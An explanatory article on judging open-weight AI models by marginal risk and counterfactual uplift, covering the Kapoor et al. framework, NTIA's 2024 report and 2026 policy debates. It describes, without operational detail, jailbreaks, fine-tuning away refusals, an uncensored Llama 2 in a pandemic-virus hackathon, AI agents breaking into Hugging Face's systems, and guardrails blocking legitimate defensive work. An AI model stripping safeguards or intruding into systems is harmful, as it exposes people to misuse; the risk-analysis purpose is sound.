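# Marginal risk and counterfactual uplift in judging open-weight AI models

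## What does it mean to judge an open model by the risk it adds?

Marginal risk is the harm that a new technology adds to the harm people could already do without it. In AI policy, the term comes up mostly when a developer considers publishing a model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. "Marginal" here means "additional", as it does in economics, so a marginal risk can be very large. To estimate it, an analyst subtracts the harm expected if the weights stay private from the harm expected if the developer publishes them.

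An open-weight model (open model for short) has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let people take home and do what they want with, while other companies control every interaction with it.

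A developer that keeps the weights can filter requests, watch for suspicious accounts and cut them off. Publishing the weights gives up most of that control. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that studied open models for the president in 2024, described how users can fine-tune an open model, or train it further on their own examples, to remove the refusals that the developer trained in. They can also run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do. No one can recall the copies. A hosting site may take the files down, but people who already have them can pass them on, and the French company Mistral AI once published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. The safeguards on closed models can fail too, because people "jailbreak" them by wording a request so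 that the model answers what it should refuse.

In 2023 some researchers linked open models to weapons of mass death. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, reported on a hackathon in which participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The participants gave openly malicious prompts to the ordinary version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and to a "Spicy" version that the organisers had tuned to remove its censorship. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well the developer had safeguarded those models.

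A month earlier, the same dispute had come up at a closed US Senate forum on AI. Gizmodo reported that Tristan Harris of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology claimed his centre had got Llama 2 to give instructions for making dangerous biological compounds. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly answered that the information was already on the internet.

Harris and Zuckerberg could both have been right, because Harris was describing what a person could get out of the model and Zuckerberg what the same person could get without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used the biological dispute to show how researchers who leave that comparison unstated can reach completely different conclusions about the same model. They proposed a six-step framework for judging open models by the risk they add beyond closed models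 and older technology such as web search. NTIA adopted a similar definition of marginal risk a few months later. By January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was a "high-level consensus" that people should evaluate the risks of openness this way.

Zuckerberg's reply is an empirical claim, though, and whether it holds depends on the model. It is strong for a model that repeats what Wikipedia already has, but much weaker for one that talks a novice through a failed laboratory procedure, because the novice lacks skill and a search engine supplies mostly text.

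### Two worlds and one formula

The analyst compares two versions of the same near future, one in which anybody can download the new model and one in which it isn't released. Both have the same criminals, police and web search. Fraud and hacking also happen in the version without the release, which is the baseline, so the analyst attributes to the release only the difference in harm between the two versions.

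The marginal risk an analyst finds therefore depends heavily on how they describe the baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives the example of a world in which the attacker has no AI. The main alternative in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* is a world that already contains the most dangerous models on the market.

To put numbers on either world, risk analysts break a threat into factors. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the product of how often somebody sets off a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm results if it does. They first estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate them again for attackers who have it. For a single threat:

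expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm in the baseline

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts at online theft a year. With web search alone, 2% of the attempts succeed, or 20 a year. A developer then publishes a new open model, the criminals all use it, and 5% of the attempts succeed, or 50 a year. The release adds 30 successful thefts a year. If each one costs its victim $10,000, expected harm rises from $200,000 to $500,000 a year, so the marginal risk is $300,000 a year. The 20 thefts that would have happened anyway still matter, but withholding the model would not have prevented them.

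The formula covers one threat at a time. An open model might help thieves a good deal, forgers a little and bomb-makers hardly at all, so a full assessment needs a separate estimate for each threat. Each threat often needs separate estimates for different types of attacker too, since an amateur and a state agency have very different chances of success without the model.

The added risk can also be negative. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, used open models to investigate after AI agents from OpenAI broke into its systems in July 2026. According to CBS News, the guardrails on leading closed models had blocked the work because they misclassified it as an attack. Defenders who can use a model freely may lower the attackers' chance of success or shorten the damage, and an estimate of added risk should count both effects.

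Marginal risk can be near zero even when a lot of harm is happening. If an equally capable open model had been available all along in the invented example, the baseline would already include 50 successes a year and the new release would add none. Absolute risk, the total expected harm from every source, would be as high as in the first version of the example. NTIA endorsed the marginal-risk comparison mainly to guard against rules that treat open models more strictly than equally risky alternatives. It added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

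### Why uplift and marginal risk come apart

Researchers who test models usually measure counterfactual uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the baseline tools. In the invented example, the uplift is three percentage points, or a factor of two and a half. Uplift is only one input to marginal risk, which is a change in expected harm.

Suppose that only one criminal in ten uses the new model. Then 100 attempts succeed at the 5% rate and 900 at the old 2%, which makes 23 successes, so the release adds 3 instead of 30. The model is still just as useful to each criminal who uses it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) focuses mainly on this kind of adoption and criticizes the practice of inferring danger directly from a model's test scores. It argues that how often attackers use an AI capability depends partly on how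 reliable the model is and partly on outside conditions, such as whether it makes an existing criminal business much cheaper to run. Observed adoption was still low when the paper appeared in February 2025. That may have changed, but the distinction between how useful a model is to attackers and how many of them use it still holds.

Tests also tend to cover one task, while an attack is a series of them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, treat each stage of a cyberattack as necessary and multiply the stages' chances of success, each conditional on success at the stage before. Suppose the theft with a 2% chance of success includes one stage that already succeeds 90% of the time. A model that made that stage certain to succeed would raise the chance of the whole theft from 2% to about 2.2%. Doing the same for a stage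 that succeeds 10% of the time would raise it to 20%.

Uplift and risk differ most when very few people want to cause the harm. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models one such case, in which a lone attacker or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He assumes that future AI systems would coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack, with no further safeguards in place. Among roughly 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, the share able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza rises in his model from about 1% to about 11%. Across all groups, the number of people who could engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000.

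That is an enormous uplift, but Righetti also estimates that only about three in every hundred million such graduates would try in a given year, and he assumes that AI help would raise this to six. In his model, the yearly probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, or roughly one epidemic in a century, even though nearly a million people could cause one.

A small rise in probability can still mean many expected deaths, because the formula also includes the number of people an epidemic would kill. Righetti puts the deaths from an epidemic that takes off at around 2.5 million, so the extra probability adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. His ranges are wide. With AI help, the 90% interval for the yearly probability runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting, reviewed his risk model and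 gave a somewhat smaller median rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%. Most of the inputs are informed judgement, since there are no past lone-attacker epidemics to count. The 12,000 figure also covers AI coaching from any source, so it would be the marginal risk of one open model only if that model were the sole source of such help.

A tool that makes a crime easier may draw in people who would not otherwise have attempted it, as in Righetti's doubling of the would-be attackers. A laboratory comparison cannot measure this effect, because the experimenter recruits the participants and tells them to try. If the open model in the invented example brought in 500 extra attempts a year, 1,500 attempts at a 5% success rate would yield 75 successes. The release would then add 55 successes a year, 25 of them from attempts that nobody would have made without it.

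Murray, Quarks and colleagues call a rise in the chance that an attack succeeds "efficacy uplift" and a rise in the number of attacks "volume uplift". The second term stretches "uplift" well past its usual meaning of better individual performance. Across the nine cyberattack scenarios they modelled, neither kind consistently drove the increase in risk. Their numbers deserve caution because nine human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario. For the rest, the team relied mostly on a language model simulating various experts, with one human reviewer. They describe the results as illustrative and warn against reading them as forecasts.

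### The question in late 2026

The dispute in 2023 was largely about models that nobody had built yet, but by July 2026 it concerned one that people could download. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, alarmed Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it suspected of copying American research. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, responded with a joint letter asking the government not to restrict open models.

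Open models now trail the best closed ones by months. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a UK government estimate that puts the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. Measured against the best closed models, a new open model therefore adds little capability that paying customers did not have half a year earlier. It mainly adds permanent access to that capability without monitoring. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its closed model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned the accounts. It could do so partly because it runs the system those people were using, and nobody can monitor a copy on a private machine in that way.

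Commercial interests make the argument harder for outsiders to judge. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute argues that American companies are warning about risk while cheaper open models erode their advantage, though he thinks many of the safety views are sincere. The letter's signatories also have business interests.

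Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign. He wrote in July 2026 that open models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones because developers can hardly apply guardrails, monitor use or withdraw the weights. He also opposed a ban and argued that whether open models add risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

A good experiment with a control group can supply part of the answer by measuring the change in a person's chance of success. Criminologists, intelligence analysts and epidemiologists have to estimate how many people will try and how much harm each success will do, and their answers are much less certain. Even the part that can be tested is often missing, because most current evaluations of open models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools and closed models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk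 Management Framework* (2026).

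## How does the academic framework assess marginal risk?

The six-step framework of Kapoor and colleagues grew out of a debate about regulation in 2023, when governments were drafting rules for AI and some proposals would have restricted open models. Researchers in that debate held a workshop on the subject in September, which they describe in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter post *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* In a December policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examined seven kinds of misuse of foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2). For most of them, they found little rigorous evidence that open models had added to the risk from closed models or search engines. They called for research comparing these risks, and two months later a group of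 25 authors published the framework as a method for doing so.

The 25 researchers called their work a position paper. Some of them worked for organisations that release open models, including Meta and EleutherAI, which is a possible source of bias, though the paper's most worrying conclusion is unfavourable to open models.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, in which computer-security specialists write down who might attack a system, and how, before they decide what to protect. The analyst applies the method to one kind of misuse at a time. For example, an analyst might ask whether a new open language model will worsen spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that looks as if someone wrote it personally to the victim.

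The analyst starts with *threat identification*, which specifies what the attacker does, who they are and what resources they have. Both a lone fraudster who writes badly and a state agency with a staff of writers may send phishing emails, but a model that writes well helps the fraudster far more. An analyst who doesn't name the attacker can easily describe one who doesn't exist, with the fraudster's gain from the model and the agency's power to do damage.

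For phishing, *existing risk* is the phishing that would happen without open models. Fraudsters wrote convincing emails before they had language models, so an analyst who ignores existing risk will wrongly count every AI-written phishing email as an addition to the total.

*Existing defences* are whatever already guards against an attack, including laws. Email services filter out suspicious messages, and browsers and operating systems have several layers of protection against malware. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the text of a phishing email is usually harmless and that the danger lies in the software that comes with it. An experiment on how convincing the text is therefore doesn't show how many people will be robbed.

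The analyst then looks for *evidence of marginal risk*. The model may only repeat information attackers can already get, such as facts from Wikipedia. It may lead to more attacks that existing defences can stop. Or it may evade or overwhelm those defences, and Kapoor and colleagues give the example of police facing a flood of AI-generated child abuse images. The analyst can also compare the open model with a closed one, but then has to check how well the closed model's safeguards work, since people get round those too.

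Comparing only the information available can understate the added risk. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, note that search engines typically log every query, so their operators can look back for gaps in moderation. Someone who got a dangerous paragraph from a model on a laptop would leave no such record, even if a search engine would have returned the same text. Search logs therefore belong among the existing defences, even when the text is already on the internet.

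*Ease of defence* covers what defenders could still do once the model is out, including with the model itself. An analyst who skips it assumes that attackers improve while defenders don't. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the best place to stop a biological attack may be downstream of the model, and mention that a US executive order aimed to strengthen the screening of customers who buy biological sequences. Planned screening belongs under ease of defence, because counting it as an existing defence would lower the estimated risk before the screening had any effect.

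The last step is to state the *uncertainty and assumptions* behind the estimate, such as how fast models will improve, how cheap they will be to run and how quickly attackers will adopt them. Readers need these to tell when the estimate is out of date.

In the formula for expected harm, existing risk and existing defences describe the baseline, while the evidence of marginal risk and the ease of defence describe how a release would change it. Kapoor and colleagues don't ask for numbers or set a level at which marginal risk becomes too high, so two analysts could complete all six steps for the same model and still disagree about whether to call the result "low".

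### What seven earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to published studies. For each of seven kinds of misuse, they picked one study that also discussed openness and judged whether it addressed each step fully, partly or not at all.

Hazell (2023) studied spear phishing, and Musser (2023) studied the cost of running propaganda campaigns with language models. The framework's cybersecurity analysis used the passages on malware from a report by Seger and colleagues (2023) on open-sourcing capable models, and its biosecurity analysis used the hackathon paper by Gopal and colleagues. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) covered voice cloning, Lakatos (2023) covered websites that "undress" people in photographs, and Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) covered child sexual abuse material.

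| Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (Hazell) | full | part | none | none | part | none |
| Cybersecurity (Seger and colleagues) | part | none | part | none | part | none |
| Disinformation (Musser) | full | part | none | none | part | full |
| Biosecurity (Gopal and colleagues) | full | none | part | none | none | none |
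| Voice cloning (Ovadya and Whittlestone) | full | part | part | part | part | full |
| Intimate imagery (Lakatos) | full | part | none | part | part | none |
| Child abuse material (Thiel and colleagues) | full | full | full | full | full | full |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. They were mostly clear about the threat, but four of the seven contained no evidence of marginal risk by this standard.

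Musser's study shows why the missing steps matter. He gave evidence that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues object that he left out the cost of distribution, such as keeping up fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which probably exceeds the cost of writing. Suppose a propagandist spends $10,000 on writing and $90,000 on distribution. A model that halves the writing cost saves 5% of the total, but an analysis of writing costs alone would suggest a 50% saving.

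In the biosecurity paper, Gopal and colleagues didn't compare what participants got from Llama 2 with what they could have found online or got from a jailbroken closed model. They also left out controls on the purchase of raw materials and on the machines that make DNA. But their main conclusion was about future models, and a comparison with the internet of 2023 would only partly settle that. Kapoor and colleagues address this in the assumptions part of their framework, where they fault the paper for not analysing how capabilities would evolve.

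Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but is insufficient by itself to show that open models have increased the risk to society. Some of these authors were not trying to show that. Ovadya and Whittlestone, for instance, were writing about how researchers should publish work on synthetic media. The table covers only one study for each kind of misuse, and Kapoor and colleagues did the grading themselves, so it is better evidence about how people argued in 2023 than about the size of the risk. An empty cell under "evidence of marginal risk" doesn't mean that the risk is low, as Bommasani and colleagues had already pointed out in the brief.

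Thiel and colleagues' study of child abuse material completed all six steps with the evidence available in 2023. They found that less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. That figure measured the problem in 2023 and would have been a poor guide to how much open models could add. They set out the legal defences and the platforms' methods for recognising known images, then gave evidence that most of the computer-generated material came from the Stable Diffusion family of open image models and that users had disabled the watermarking. They also listed harms that a count of images would miss: new images of previous victims, offenders claiming that real photographs are fakes, and moderators having to search through lifelike fakes to find a real child. Finally, they discussed possible countermeasures and the weaknesses of each.

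The table also helps explain why the two sides kept arguing about different things. A researcher who fills in the threat column and a critic who fills in existing defences can both be right and still reach opposite conclusions.

### Two cases with opposite verdicts

Kapoor and colleagues applied the whole method themselves to two kinds of misuse, and called both analyses preliminary.

Automated vulnerability detection means using software to search other software for flaws. Attackers start with an advantage because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to worry about all of them. Well before language models, attackers had good tools such as fuzzers, which feed unexpected inputs to software until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. Defenders use the same kinds of tools to find and patch flaws first. They also layer their protections, so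 that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and pay outsiders who report bugs.

Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws in code. Criminals were advertising dark web tools that could supposedly do this, but it was unclear whether those tools ran on open models. It was also unclear whether closed models would have prevented much. Programmers routinely look for flaws in code, so a company that monitors its users has to guess which of them mean harm. In the paper's example, ChatGPT, a closed system, and Llama 2, an open model, both examined code from a recently reported vulnerability and spotted a buffer overflow, in which a program copies data into a space without checking that it fits. This one example doesn't show how often either model succeeds, but it does show a closed model answering a question that an attacker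 might ask.

Defenders stood to gain as well. Google had used language models to extend the reach of a widely used fuzzer and to explain what malicious files do, and defenders have better access than attackers to their own systems. On this basis, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Their judgement assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and spend money on using them, and that the balance between attack and defence doesn't shift dramatically as models improve. It covers the open models of early 2024 and no longer holds if any of those conditions fails. It doesn't extend to other cyber threats, and they name malware as one that needs its own analysis.

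The other case is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning here sexually explicit pictures made by altering images of a real person without consent. The people who make them range from individuals targeting someone they know to groups on Reddit or Telegram. This harm also had a long history. People had used Photoshop for it for years, and by 2020 a Telegram bot with older face-swapping technology had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Existing defences were weak because the software ran on ordinary computers and had already spread widely. The main protection was for platforms to remove the pictures, with help from nonprofits such as Stop NCII, which coordinates removals.

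Open image models made this considerably worse. A skilled user can fine-tune a model to produce sexual images of a particular person, then share it for unskilled people to use. Developers of closed image models can block such requests, but users of an open model can easily remove the block. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents, including one in a Spanish town where teenage girls received fake nude pictures of themselves. Defence is also hard because many of the best-known image models run on an iPhone or a MacBook. Even if later models came with robust safeguards, people could keep misusing those already published.

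The analyses of fake nude images and automated bug-finding both start with a harm that predates open models and the older tools used to cause it, but they differ when they compare open models with closed ones. A company can refuse a request for a naked picture of a named classmate because it is plainly abusive, so publishing the weights removes a safeguard that worked. Requests to check code for bugs usually aren't abusive, so there was less of a safeguard to lose. Open models also help defenders in only one of these cases. A bank can run a bug-finding model on its own software, but the girls in the Spanish town gain nothing from having an image generator.

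Kapoor and colleagues also didn't propose keeping image models closed, even though they found a high marginal risk. They thought it was generally too late to stop the models from spreading, and instead backed action against the fine-tuned versions that people build for this purpose and against the pictures themselves. They assessed open image models as a class, compared with Photoshop and closed services. A developer deciding on one more release in 2024 faced a different comparison, because earlier open models were already in circulation.

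### From a verdict to a decision

In the December 2023 brief, Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy often works better at a choke point downstream of the model. They considered online platforms a better target than models for limiting propaganda, because propagandists find it harder to reach an audience than to write the text. They also warned that some proposed rules were badly aimed. Requiring licences for models that take a great deal of computing power to train would miss the image models behind the best-documented harms, which take vastly less.

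Other proposals would have unintentionally burdened open developers. If the law makes a developer liable for whatever people do with a model, a company that runs its model as a service can at least control its use, but one that has published the weights can't. Duties to watermark AI output cause a similar problem, because the watermarks of the time didn't survive fine-tuning. This is a strong argument, but it concerns the burden of a rule, which can be heavy for open developers whether the marginal risk is high or low. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in *Science* that October.

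Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework can't determine whether a model should be released. It provides no way to weigh the marginal benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and it leaves out what society loses when a developer holds a model back. Gains to defenders count, under ease of defence, only to the extent that they reduce the misuse being assessed. The framework doesn't include benefits such as cheaper medical software or better research.

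The method also covers only harms that somebody has thought of, because the analyst must start by naming a threat. What Kapoor and colleagues call "unknown unknowns" therefore never enter the assessment. They left out scenarios in which AI systems take over, which they called speculative. A finding that a model adds little risk applies only to the threats the analyst listed.

Analysts may identify a good defence that nobody puts in place. To reduce fake intimate images, developers of open models would have to work with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where people share customised image models. An analyst can recommend this cooperation, but somebody else has to arrange it, and a risk estimate that assumes it will happen may be too low.

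### What later authors kept and changed

Some of the same researchers, including Kapoor, soon extended the method beyond the model itself. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) argued that nobody can judge safety from the model alone. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model can add a content filter or usage logs, but may also introduce new risks. On this view, an analyst should assess the product and the setting in which people use it. This approach works better for ordinary businesses than for criminals, who can leave out the filter.

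*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) makes the comparison more detailed. It divides a cyberattack into seven stages, following an established model called the cyber kill chain, and considers what AI adds at each stage. It then does the same for defences and uses both analyses to predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Separating the stages helps with the vagueness Kapoor and colleagues criticised, since "cyber risk" can mean anything from scouting a target to stealing its data. But the paper compares advanced AI in general with traditional attack methods, so its results don't show how much publishing the weights contributes.

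The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also narrows the idea of marginal risk, noting that studies of it are often called "uplift studies". An uplift experiment provides evidence for only one step of the assessment, so treating its result as the whole assessment leaves out existing defences and anything defenders might do next.

The fullest reworking is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI. It keeps the comparison with existing tools and closed models and adds worst-case testing, in which the developer fine-tunes its own model for harm to see what a skilled attacker could make it do. Kapoor and colleagues asked analysts to state their assumptions about future capabilities, while Z.AI and Concordia AI want developers to retest whenever the training data, the model's tools or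 the form of release materially changes.

They also base testing recommendations on the comparison, which the 2024 paper did not. An open model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified evaluation. This is practical, but a capability ranking is a rough substitute for marginal risk. An open model well behind the best closed one could still be the most capable system that anyone can run without supervision. The two organisations partly allow for this elsewhere by recommending that developers treat an open model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one.

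Evidence on marginal risk has developed more slowly than the frameworks for assessing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much counterfactual risk open models pose compared with closed ones, and cites the 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues for this.

In March 2024 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) sent the US agency NTIA a comment recommending a shorter, five-element version of the framework. The comment merged existing risk and existing defences into "background conditions" and replaced ease of defence with "resilience to marginal risk".

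## How did the 2024 NTIA report use marginal risk to decide against restrictions?

In Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights and to advise him on policy. The department worked through NTIA, which published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but it acknowledged that restrictions could later become justified and proposed a way for officials to notice if that happened.

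The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as general-purpose models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and performed very well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. A model of that size also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. The minimum size later affected which harms NTIA could count.

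In the Federal Register notice that opened its consultation, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA asked how the risks of published weights compare with those of closed models and other kinds of software, and how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Alan Davidson, who headed the agency, was already using the phrase "marginal risks" during the consultation, according to CDO Magazine's *NTIA seeks feedback on risks and benefits of open weight AI models*.

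### What the commenters asked for

NTIA received 332 comments and reported that commenters generally agreed with judging open models by their marginal risks and benefits, quoting 17 in a footnote. Meta asked for a comparison with older technologies and with closed models. Microsoft, Mozilla, GitHub, the US Chamber of Commerce, and several academics and nonprofits also supported the approach. Some of these commenters had a commercial stake in the outcome, since Meta publishes open models and GitHub hosts them. Databricks, a data and AI company, went further and argued that developers should be free to publish weights even for frontier models.

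The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit, wanted the comparison to also include smaller models, because their spread would be much harder to control. CDT (2024) warned that broad rules based on speculative risks could sacrifice substantial benefits.

Commenters who agreed on the method still disagreed about the danger. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), accepted the marginal comparison but was more worried, arguing that current biological capabilities are a poor guide to future ones. Its best example was Evo, an open model that designs DNA, RNA and proteins. For safety, Evo's developers had excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Less than a month after the release, somebody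 had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Those viruses aren't known to cause disease, but the case showed that a developer's choice of training data does little to limit what people can do with a model once they download it. The centre asked the government to plan for open models that could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, and to consider narrow export controls.

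Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised a concern about rival states in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024). He pointed out that American export controls limit the chips on which Chinese laboratories can train large models. A laboratory can get around this limit by downloading the weights of an American model that is already trained.

The clearest dissent came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of advanced AI. MIRI (2024) wanted a precedent under which developers publish weights only if they can be confident that publication won't cause significant harm. It argued that nobody can reliably rule out a dangerous capability, even after training, and nobody can take back published weights. MIRI didn't criticize the marginal risk approach by name. It thought 2024's systems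 probably posed no catastrophic risk, and it saw research benefits in keeping current models more open.

The disagreement would show up with a more capable model. Suppose people can already download a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, and a developer wants to publish another one just as good. MIRI's rule forbids the second release, but under a marginal test it adds little risk.

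### Three conditions, all of which must hold

NTIA limited its analysis to risks and benefits that policy could plausibly affect, and counted one as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater for large models with published weights than for large models without them.
- It is greater for these large models than for smaller AI models and for other technologies, such as search engines.
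- It comes from models that developers will publish in future, over and above the open models already in circulation.

NTIA included a comparison with earlier open models, which Meta and CDT didn't ask for in the passages it quoted. It did so because nobody can "un-release" weights, so a restriction can do the most about models that are still private. The agency said the comparison mattered mainly for policies that restrict publication. Other measures, such as a better spam filter, can reduce harm from models that are already released.

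An invented example shows how much the conditions exclude when an analyst applies them together. Suppose that a novice with a new open model has a 15% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure. The novice has other options:

| What the novice could use instead | Chance of success | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 5% | 10 points |
| A smaller AI model | 8% | 7 points |
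| A large open model already in circulation | 12% | 3 points |
| A closed model that the novice can jailbreak | 14% | 1 point |

An analyst who compares the new model only with web search will report that it triples the novice's chances. Under NTIA's conditions, the increase has to hold in every comparison, so only the last point of it counts. NTIA didn't say how large the difference must be, but applying its conditions in practice means comparing a new model with the best substitute an attacker already has.

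The result can change without any change in the new model. If the closed developer improves its safeguards until the novice gets nothing useful from the closed model, that model is no longer a relevant comparison, and the new release adds three points over the older open model.

Kapoor and colleagues had found a high marginal risk from open image models that people use to make fake nude pictures. The executive order's size limit excludes these models too. NTIA acknowledged that they, and the models behind AI-generated child abuse material, are far below ten billion parameters. Large models therefore add little to this harm beyond what smaller ones already make possible, so it largely fails the second condition in the list. NTIA still cited these images as a reason why restrictions on large models could miss serious problems.

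NTIA cautioned that a developer may still be unwise to release a model that doesn't meet the three conditions for special government restrictions on open weights. It also wanted the government to manage the risks of both open and closed models.

### What NTIA found on weapons and hacking

NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than the internet did. The evidence was weaker than this suggests. The early studies found no statistically significant advantage over web search, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described them as small, and a small study can easily miss a real but modest effect. In OpenAI's study, the experts who used GPT-4 still scored higher on all five measures of planning.

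NTIA gave two reasons why open weights might add to the danger later. People who can't jailbreak a closed model could misuse an open one, and modified copies could circulate, with instructions for misuse, without the developer's knowledge. Researchers had stripped the safety training from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200. But information may not be the main obstacle to making a weapon, since somebody still has to obtain the materials and equipment and produce the agent. The agency couldn't say how much easier it would be to misuse an open model than to jailbreak a future closed one, and its own first condition depends on that difference.

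NTIA also called the marginal risk in cybersecurity unclear and thought it probably varied with the type of attack and the skill of the attacker. The risk from phishing and other ways of deceiving people seemed most likely to increase in the near term. Modifying an open model might also be more practical than defeating a closed model's safeguards, especially for groups that attack regularly and have their own data to train on. But attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, and some might not bother to rebuild their methods around AI. Defenders could also use open models without sending confidential data to another company.

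NTIA acknowledged that these findings about mid-2024 models revealed little about later ones. Researchers mostly test models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive too late to stop its release.

### Why the agency chose to watch

One of the three policies NTIA weighed was restricting open weights, through outright bans, export controls, licences or a rule that developers widen access in stages. Restrictions might keep some capabilities from terrorists and rival states, but they would make advanced models harder for outsiders to study and might push investment abroad. Developers in other countries could keep publishing weights, and some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects sharing weights as speech.

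At the other extreme, officials could leave openness to the market or promote it with subsidies and government purchasing. Some commenters wanted roughly this. Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* argued that developers should choose how open to be, since nobody had shown specific risks beyond those of closed models. NTIA mainly worried that a hands-off government would learn too little about new dangers to respond to them.

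NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models and build up the ability to act. It judged the evidence too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. A ban would have made evidence harder to collect, because researchers learn about open models by using them.

NTIA presented its decision against restrictions as an even-handed reading of uncertain evidence, but in practice the uncertainty let developers keep publishing while the government learned more. NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before the government restricted access, and reserved intervention for cases where marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. MIRI would have put the burden of proof on developers, and the dispute over who should bear it continues.

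### Collecting evidence and measuring the runway

NTIA recommended a programme to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. The agency admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. Officials would need to hire technical specialists, social scientists and lawyers, support outside research, and encourage or sometimes require audits.

For each risk, the responsible agency would keep a file of indicators, their thresholds and possible responses. NTIA illustrated this with a grid for a weapon made with a model's help. One axis shows the least-qualified person who can make it, from an average adult to someone with a specialised doctorate. The other shows the source of the materials, from a local shop to a heavily regulated supplier. If a person with a specialised master's degree can make the weapon with materials from an unregulated specialist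 supplier, officials should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the same person needs a heavily regulated supplier, the suggested response is to do nothing.

The grid shows how much of the response may lie outside AI, but it isn't a full marginal test. It has no place to record what the same person could do without the model, although NTIA told the experts who fill it in to consider how much additional help the model gives. It also doesn't separate open models from closed ones, and its option to restrict models covers both.

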